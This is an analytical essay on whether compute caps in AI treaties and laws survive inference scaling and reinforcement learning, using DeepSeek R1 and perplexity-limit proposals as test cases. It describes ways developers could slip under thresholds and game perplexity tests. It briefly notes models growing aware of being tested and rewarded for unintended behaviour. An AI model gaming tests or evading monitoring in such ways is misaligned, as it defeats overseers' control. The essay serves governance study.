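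How much the loop would weaken a cap depends on what the cap counts and how. The EU's AI Act counts inference during training, so a long loop would cross its threshold. But as Ord reads the Act, the resulting duties begin only when a company puts the model on the European market, and the company could make great progress in private before then. A cap would apply even if the company released nothing. It could still miss most of the computation, as with AlphaGo Zero's self-play, if it counted only parameter updates. It could also fail if it treated each turn of the loop as a separate training run, because each of a thousand turns could stay below the limit.

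### Compute as a measure of risk

Other critics doubt that training compute was ever a good measure. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published two months before o1 appeared, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She noted that small models routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning had all improved results with little or no additional training compute.

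These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute limit than they look, because they compare only parameter counts. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on far more text can take as much compute to train as a large one. The comparisons still show that a limit on model size would have become less effective over time.

Hooker's other objections do not depend on the leaderboard. Two models can use the same number of operations and pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. Risk also depends on the whole system, since several weak models may work together or use outside tools. Developers will also adapt to any threshold that has legal consequences. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological data. Hooker pointed out that a developer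 could avoid it by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data. She recommended adjusting thresholds each year based on the models being released, and using an index that combines several measures of risk.

Her argument applies most directly to rules that decide which models get scrutiny. A cap can still work when compute is only loosely related to risk, if it is set far enough below the dangerous level, although it will then forbid many harmless models. But if the compute needed to reach that level of risk keeps falling, the cap will stop working unless someone keeps lowering it.

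### Four ways to stay under a limit

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that could keep a developer below the American and European thresholds.

Fine-tuning lets a developer start with a model just under the compute threshold and train it further. The US order did not specify whether the extra operations counted, while EU law does count them. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derived the figure from scaling experiments in which a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. The smallest improvement they regard as statistically reliable is 2 per cent, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. The weakness of this test is that it would have excluded R1's post-training,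 which took less than 1 per cent as many operations as V3's training.

Model reuse includes distillation, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut training compute by up to a factor of about ten. A company might train a large "incognito" teacher, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. Training the teacher would itself violate a cap, unless the company trained it before the cap took effect.

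Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, which saves an estimated 20 to 76 per cent. The remaining technique is to use more inference than would minimise total cost. This can replace an estimated two orders of magnitude of training compute, within limits.

Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion all involve further training, so a better counting rule could cover much of what they add. But extra inference can be added without further training, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but that these thresholds are not enough on their own to govern AI.

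Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides the problem into three gaps:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a model trained below a threshold can match frontier models when it reasons for longer.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test run with a small inference budget can miss what the same model does with a large one.
- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors may be unable to see a model's chain of thought, and a visible one may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

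Software agents make all of these problems worse, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model. Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent whose base model passes its safety tests on its own, but once it can run code and search the web, it repeatedly looks for weaknesses in a system and tries attacks.

Only threshold decoupling is an argument about caps themselves. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 while staying below the EU's threshold. But o1 also reasons at length, so the match doesn't show how much of R1's performance came from inference. MIRI's lower cap would also have prohibited R1's training. Evaluation staleness does matter for treaties that allow smaller training runs subject to approval, because an inspector who tested a model briefly could approve one much more capable than the test showed.

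### Why a cap might still hold

The case for caps begins with officials' ability to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, called it the most suitable metric then available for choosing which models to regulate, partly because outsiders can verify it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are most concerned with verification in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that governments can enforce a limit on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. The draft aims to stop training before anyone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference. After that point, governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures.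 Because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, they deliberately set the limit low.

A low cap also partly answers Ord's example. If 10,000 times as much inference can make a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 model, a government that fears the 10^27 model can set its cap at 10^24. The gain from inference affects where the cap should be, but makes every cap useless only if the gain has no predictable upper bound.

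Defenders of caps expect a limit to what reinforcement learning and long reasoning can add, because they think both work with what the base model already contains. A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to combine what it knows and catch mistakes, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite studies in which fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities.

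In *Position* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues consider this objection to their view that rules focused on the model are becoming less effective. They acknowledge that many of the best-known gains from added tools came from systems built on models at or near the frontier. One is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that finds security flaws in software. They reply that weaker models are improving too, so more people can do dangerous things even if the most capable systems still need the largest models. That is a good reason to worry about misuse, but a treaty against superintelligence mainly concerns the most capable systems, and for those the objection still largely holds.

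Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument against published benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI. Scores rose with longer reasoning and then levelled off, and models trained with more compute did better at any given inference budget. These results suggest that the best performance requires a lot of both training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference can add only so much to a given amount of training, though newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off.

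The data came from single runs of each benchmark, so they do not cover the practice of sampling many answers and keeping the good ones. Laboratories use that practice to make training data, and Ruiloba Portilla accepts that Ord's second channel remains a challenge. Inference is getting much cheaper, and developers increasingly train smaller models on more text, which further lowers the cost of generating reasoning examples. Both trends would help a developer run the loop, but neither is evidence that anyone is doing so.

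Large-scale reinforcement learning is also a large training run. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4, and puts the post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times MIRI's limit for an entire training run. If frontier results require reinforcement learning on this scale, a cap will stop them as long as it counts reinforcement learning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover pretraining alone or post-training and inference as well.

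Heavy use of inference needs chips too. The sixteen H100s that could produce one 100-million-token answer in 77 minutes could produce about 19 such answers a day, or nearly 1.9 million ordinary ones. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, a given stock of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. He also expects stolen or published model weights to become somewhat less valuable, because whoever obtains them still has to pay for the inference. Under a chip limit, a covert project could therefore still answer a few hard questions, but would find it difficult to run the equivalent of a large research staff.

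Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research as well as training FLOP, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted compute. They cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Restricting research also matters for inference. If getting past a plateau takes substantial research, as Ord thinks, stopping that research would help keep the plateau in place. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a chip count, so this part of the case is weaker.

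They warn that a sudden advance that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a "major risk" to the agreement, and that it might come with little warning. They regard reasoning models as an early sign that the importance of large training runs may be changing. In late 2025 they thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it less so.

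### What divides the two views

Ord supplies arguments to both sides. His February essay said inference scaling threatened to "break" the use of compute thresholds. By October he wrote that it would "complicate" them, but that governments need not abandon them. He argued that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer reasoning and are still likely to be the most capable. He also called reinforcement learning for frontier models extremely inefficient, and offered as inconclusive evidence that Grok 4 did not seem to have improved much despite all its post-training. If he is right, reinforcement learning is a poor way around a cap, and more of the threat to caps comes from inference at deployment.

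A central dispute is therefore over what reinforcement learning adds to a fixed base model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference. It also says that data on how reinforcement learning scales is limited, and suggests that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3.

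The two sides also disagree about how far inference can replace training. In one example, Ord applies a single exchange rate between inference and training compute across four orders of magnitude. Defenders of caps expect that replacing the same amount of training will take more and more inference, until no amount is enough. Both could be right about different tasks, since longer reasoning helps most where a model can check its answers. A cap might therefore work in some fields but not others.

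Even a correctly chosen limit is useful only if inspectors can tell when someone exceeds it. Scher and colleagues assume that monitors can distinguish inference on an existing model from the training of a new one. Reinforcement learning rollouts blur that difference because they are inference run during training. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning also requires devices to exchange fewer parameter updates, which makes it easier to spread across separate sites. If monitors cannot detect such runs, even a strict enough cap could fail to stop a covert project.

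## Proposals to widen the cap or replace it

If reinforcement learning can get around a cap on pretraining, the cap could be widened or replaced. The main proposals would cap post-training separately, apply one cap to all of a model's training, limit how well the base model predicts text, or restrict what people do with finished models. DeepSeek's R1 is a useful test for each. DeepSeek trained a base model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, then used only about 2 × 10^22 more to turn it into a strong reasoning model. An effective rule should prevent that, or at least ensure that officials learn of it.

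### A separate limit on post-training

MIRI's draft agreement, from November 2025, deals with post-training most directly. It caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The first cap has an exception that would let people keep using and post-training any model made before the agreement, however much compute went into it. Without the separate limit on post-training, a developer could take the largest model in existence and apply reinforcement learning to it for years.

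MIRI would rather limit capabilities than operations, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. As a precaution, MIRI put the limit well below the current frontier, although it doesn't think frontier models are dangerous yet in the relevant sense. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

The limit is looser than it looks, because training becomes more efficient while an agreement is being negotiated. MIRI imagines its draft taking effect after one or two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The compute used for all of R1's training, including its base model, falls within that range. MIRI suspects that efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year.

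MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are bets. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, is too little even with algorithms that someone develops illegally afterwards. For runs between the two levels, monitors would probably check the developer's methods against a whitelist of those that predate the agreement. A copy of R1 would pass, because GRPO and the rest of DeepSeek's recipe are already public and would be on the list.

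MIRI gives no separate reason for choosing 10^23 for post-training, which is simply a tenth of the overall limit. DeepSeek's figures give some idea of what it would allow, assuming that the monitoring threshold also applies to post-training:

| Training | Estimated FLOP | Status under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V3-Base on finished reasoning examples | 3 to 4 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
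| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 | Near the monitoring threshold |
| All of R1's post-training, from DeepSeek's settings | About 2 × 10^22 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| The same, from chip-hours at 20 to 40 per cent utilisation | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | At or above the limit |
| V4-Pro's post-training, if a tenth of its pretraining | About 10^24 | Ten times the limit |

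The best estimate is that DeepSeek could have made R1 while staying well under the cap. But an inspector who knew only how many chips it used and for how long, and assumed they ran as efficiently as in pretraining, would have reported a violation. DeepSeek could have replied that its chips were idle most of the time while the longest answers were being finished. That would probably have been true, but a developer that was cheating would say the same. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this dispute. It would also penalise inefficient developers and reward those who kept their chips busy.

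The drafters may have thought their limit was stricter than it is. Scher and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, give R1's total training compute as about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This matches the sum of V3's pretraining compute and Epoch AI's early estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the reinforcement learning. If that estimate had been right, R1's reinforcement learning would have used about six times the post-training limit.

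With 10^23 FLOP, a model the size of V3 can generate and learn from 34 to 42 million answers of 8,000 tokens each, six to eight times as many as R1-Zero wrote. A model with 5 billion active parameters could learn from seven times as many as the V3-sized model. The limit therefore allows small models far more practice than large ones. That is reasonable if small models are less dangerous, but it makes the number of operations a poor measure of how much a model has practised.

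A post-training limit also needs rules for adding up compute across runs. If each run counted separately, a developer could stop just below 10^23 FLOP, save the model and start a new run from it. DeepSeek's newer method trains ten or more specialists and merges them. If each specialist had its own allowance, the merged model could be built with 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

With those rules in place, the limit would stop reinforcement learning on the scale that leading developers now use, but the exception for older models would still let a developer repeat R1's training on a better base model. How much this matters depends on when the agreement starts, because the most capable system that anyone could legally build is roughly the best base model available at that point plus 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Every strong base model that a company publishes before then permanently raises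 that level.

### Counting all training compute

California and the European Union each add up all the compute that goes into a model and compare the total with a single threshold. Both thresholds are for reporting, but a treaty could count compute the same way for a cap.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

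The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same developer as more work on the same model, so the total includes compute for reinforcement learning and its rollouts.

Counting reinforcement learning makes almost no difference for R1. V3 and R1 together used a third of the compute allowed under the European threshold and a thirtieth of that allowed under the Californian one, and reinforcement learning accounts for less than 1 per cent of their total. If DeepSeek had used ten times as much compute for post-training, the total would have risen by about 6 per cent. Including reinforcement learning matters only when it approaches the scale of pretraining, as it reportedly did for Grok 4. In that case, a rule that ignored it would miss half of the compute.

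A total count is least effective when one company post-trains another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For V3, that would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than fifty times what DeepSeek used to post-train R1. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^22. R1's post-training would fall just under this cutoff on the direct count but far over it on the estimate from chip-hours.

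SB 53 is narrower still on this point, because it applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A start-up that gave R1-style training to the largest open model would have no duties as a frontier developer under the law.

These choices are sensible for a disclosure law, since neither government wanted to regulate every firm that fine-tunes a chatbot, but they would leave serious gaps in a treaty. A treaty's cap would need to track compute by model weights rather than by company, so that whoever trains a model further inherits the total already used on it. A strict version of that rule, though, would prohibit any further training of a model already over the cap, even a small safety fix. MIRI avoids this problem by giving older models a new compute allowance, but that allowance also permits R1-style training.

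Even a cap that counts all training compute goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of that year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even with every stage of training counted.

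backslashN considers this very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, called Plan A, assumes that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because monitors will be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If the frontier takes less compute than outsiders thought, clusters too small to be monitored will become dangerous sooner. In a reply, another user, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

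The news is less damaging to MIRI's cap of 10^24, which is a hundred times lower than 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 run would match today's 10^26 run in a little over four years. However, Kaplan's figure is an upper bound, and backslashN quotes the statement as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". If some frontier models used 2 × 10^25, a 10^24 run could match them in under three years. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms to prevent this, so its cap depends heavily on the part of the agreement that is hardest to verify.

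### Limiting pretraining loss

Some developers would limit the result of pretraining instead of the computing operations that go into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should adopt perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, as a shared metric and a basis for safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures with the proposal.

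To calculate the measure, a developer gives a base model some text that it has not seen. At each token, the developer records the probability that the model had assigned to the token that actually came next. Over a text of T tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (sum of the logarithms of those probabilities)

A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model gave the right tokens a geometric mean probability of about one half.

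*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current auditing methods to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested or trained. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

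This approach is attractive because better algorithms don't loosen the limit. A developer who halves the compute that pretraining needs can do twice as much under a FLOP cap, but would only reach a loss limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the years before.

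A limit on pretraining loss that allowed V3-Base would also allow R1. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, so V3, R1-Zero and R1 all have the same loss as V3-Base. The reinforcement learning that sharply raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME contest did not change that loss, though it would have slightly increased a count of training operations.

Pachocki might answer that R1-Zero only drew out what V3-Base had already learned. In his view, the many techniques developers apply to a model are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a limit on loss would also limit what reinforcement learning could achieve, though with a wide margin of error. He wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" rather than perplexity alone. He admits that he doesn't know what capabilities will appear in the range that worries him, and that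 developers may not be testing for them.

That last admission is a problem for anyone who has to choose the number. MIRI had considered forecasting from loss a year earlier and thought it unpromising, because a loss figure is not informative until someone connects it to what models can do in the world. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, who similarly complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's graph.

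### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the exchange, repeats Kaplan's example of three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss but rising scores on a capability index. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern in OpenAI's data, where almost all the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have prevented almost none of that progress.

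Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the number. As oaoage explains, a company can change it by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models look worse, which is much easier than making them look better. A developer could leave one kind of text out of pretraining so that the model fails the part of the test that covers it, then teach the material later, when the measure no longer applies.

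In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game, though a developer could deliberately do badly on a known dataset. Outside testers could make this harder by choosing the text after training and keeping it secret.

Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms adding up to 700 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70, at the edge of Pachocki's range. If the other splits it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.56, well past that range. Dividing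 by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly said that the adjustment was easy and that they weren't yet making a specific proposal. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so, as oaoage notes, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

The third objection is the most important for a cap. If companies can't improve their base models, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the worry that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A model learns to do whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer meant. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman adds that China might steal those methods, which would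 probably end the slowdown suddenly. A loss limit could therefore lead to a larger jump in capability once developers lifted it.

If a cap limits pretraining FLOP but not reinforcement learning, developers will do more reinforcement learning than they otherwise would, so estimates based on past practice will understate how much they can gain from it. This is a good argument for limiting both stages at once, even if current reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for pretraining.

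Kaplan does not reject limits altogether. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The company also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Tests like these would have detected R1's progress early enough to stop its training. R1-Zero's scores climbed over 10,400 updates, so a developer that tested its model every few hundred updates could have halted the run at an agreed level, provided it tested thoroughly and was willing to stop.

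Loss limits and capability tests don't suit a treaty between rivals very well, because inspectors need access to a model to measure its loss or capabilities. They won't have that access if a government runs a covert project, whereas they can count the chips in a building without the owner's help. Both approaches better suit companies that have already agreed to slow down and want a common signal of when to do so.

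The leading American companies have the beginnings of such an arrangement in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. The Accord appears to contain no measure of compute, since Basu's account mentions no limit on training, chips or inference. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that the companies had agreed under the Accord to develop safety standards, and suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called for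 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies should continue to build smarter AI.

### Rules on inference

Even well-designed limits on training don't restrict how much inference compute users can buy for a finished model. A government could try to regulate inference directly, and some ways of doing so are already practical.

The easiest proposal is to change how developers test their models. A regulator could require safety tests with as much inference as a determined user could afford, including many attempts at the same problem. R1-Zero scored almost nine points higher on AIME when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would have underestimated it. This rule needs no new technology, and it works both for models that a company intends to publish and for those it keeps on its own servers.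 It gives officials a better idea of what they are approving, though it doesn't restrict inference.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also limit how much each customer uses and look for suspicious patterns. Capping the length of each answer wouldn't achieve much on its own, because a customer can split the 100-million-token answer in Ord's example into 100,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each and spread them over many accounts. The company would have to track total use across accounts and know who its customers were. No company can do this for models with published weights, such as R1, which anyone with enough chips can run for as long as they like.

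Limits on total inference have a different problem, because reinforcement learning needs little of it. R1-Zero's rollouts totaled 21 to 43 billion tokens. A chatbot that wrote 4,000 tokens a day for each of ten million users would produce 40 billion tokens a day. Any limit tight enough to prevent R1's rollouts would therefore also shut down every popular AI service.

A more selective rule would let data centres run only approved models. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with a similar check. In principle, such a check would catch the training of R1-Zero, because the model's weights would have stopped matching the approved version almost as soon as training began.

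The rule would be much less effective against the shortcut DeepSeek used for one of R1's intermediate versions. A developer could have an approved model write 800,000 solutions, which is ordinary inference on unchanged weights, and then fine-tune another copy on them somewhere else. Only the fine-tuning would break the rule, and it takes 3 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below MIRI's monitoring threshold. To prevent this, a government would have to control what people do with a model's outputs. A company can hide the chain of thought and forbid its customers to train on the outputs, but no one can practically enforce such a ban once the weights are public.

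Stein-Perlman thinks it is a mistake to build a slowdown around restricting the creation of models that are too capable. He would rather cap compute, and his second choice is a required delay before developers deploy a new model. A delay would give testers time to find out what the model can do with extra inference compute. But if it applied only to public release, the developer could keep using the model internally, including to write training data for the next one.

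A cap on the number of chips avoids most of these difficulties, but it would mostly slow R1-style training rather than prevent it. The post-training that took DeepSeek twelve days on 512 chips would take a developer with 100 similar chips about two months. A developer with 16 would need more than a year, if it could train so large a model at all, since V3's parameters alone would fill about half of the chips' memory. Fine-tuning a smaller model on finished examples would still take only days.

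## How much reinforcement learning adds to a fixed base model

Defenders of training caps expect the base model to limit what reinforcement learning can add. The closest thing to a natural experiment on this comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in November and December 2026. Several models whose base versions predicted text about equally well, with almost identical losses, differ widely in what they can do after the rest of their training.

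机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) is a Chinese account of the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan. It gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column below adds scores from the public version, which Epoch AI maintains. On the public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

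| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Losses are comparable only between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3 on Anthropic's index. Its better pretraining still helped, since it beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

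The two indices agree to within two points on all seven models, but they are not independent. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code, took most of the about 300 models on its own list from the public data, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The indices differ more for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, which scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on the public one.

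### Models known to share a base

Two models with equal loss may not share a base, but DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both come from V3-Base. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. That 6.6-point gain came from post-training that took less than 1 per cent as many operations as V3's pretraining. Other Chinese models have similar gaps between their reasoning and ordinary versions, with 5.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 5.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

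These gaps are much smaller than the one between GPT-4o and o3, probably in part because the ordinary versions had already learned some reasoning. V3 learned part of its reasoning from an R1-series model, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4o before any reasoning model. OpenAI also had longer to improve its reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3.

The 6.6-point gain is roughly equivalent to a 15- to 20-fold increase in effective compute. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. Over roughly the same period, pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year and, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 12 to 15 times as much effective compute for 6 points. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that did not count reinforcement learning would therefore allow performance that previously needed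 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Some of the yearly gain came from better post-training, so pretraining alone would have needed more compute to achieve it. But the index leans towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning helps most, so the gain from reinforcement learning would probably look smaller on a broader set of tasks.

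### What else changed besides reinforcement learning

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, and that extra inference compute improves the scores but not the losses. This is because reasoning at length does not lower a model's perplexity, according to the summary of Pachocki's point in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Ord has tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for one early reasoning model. When he held the length of the chain of thought fixed, reinforcement learning gave a notable boost, but a larger part of the gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of chains about 30 times as long.

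DeepSeek's models suggest a different split. In March 2025 the company released a revised V3, made from the same base, that answers without a long reasoning phase. It scored 137.1, 4 points above the original V3, which closes most of the 6.6-point gap between the original and R1. The confidence intervals of the revised V3 and R1 overlap, so the exact share means little. Still, once a reasoning model exists to learn from, developers can apparently teach a model to reach many of the same answers while generating less text.

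Better data is harder to rule out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. OpenAI measured loss only on code, so better science text in o1's pretraining could have made o1 more capable without lowering that loss.

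Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the public one. This doesn't much affect comparisons among OpenAI's models, and it can't explain a 22-point gap between two of them. Mowshowitz gives two reasons to doubt the losses. OpenAI admits that its sample was small, and it may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

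The natural experiment therefore shows that developers made very large gains after pretraining, or at least without making models better at predicting text. It does not show how much of those gains reinforcement learning alone could produce.

### The S-shaped curve

A single comparison also can't show what happens when a developer keeps going. The most systematic study of that question is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours training models on mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

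R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the pass rate after that training. R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, a developer who uses C_mid of compute gets half of the available improvement. Ten times as much compute gets 91 per cent, and a hundred times as much gets 99 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes within about two orders of magnitude of compute, and a developer already well past the midpoint gains little by continuing with the same method.

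In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but on a far smaller model, so it probably got further into the flat part of the curve.

The performance ceiling depended on the base model. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used. This supports the case for caps, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a smaller base model. But the comparison covers only two models, tested on problems much like the ones they had trained on.

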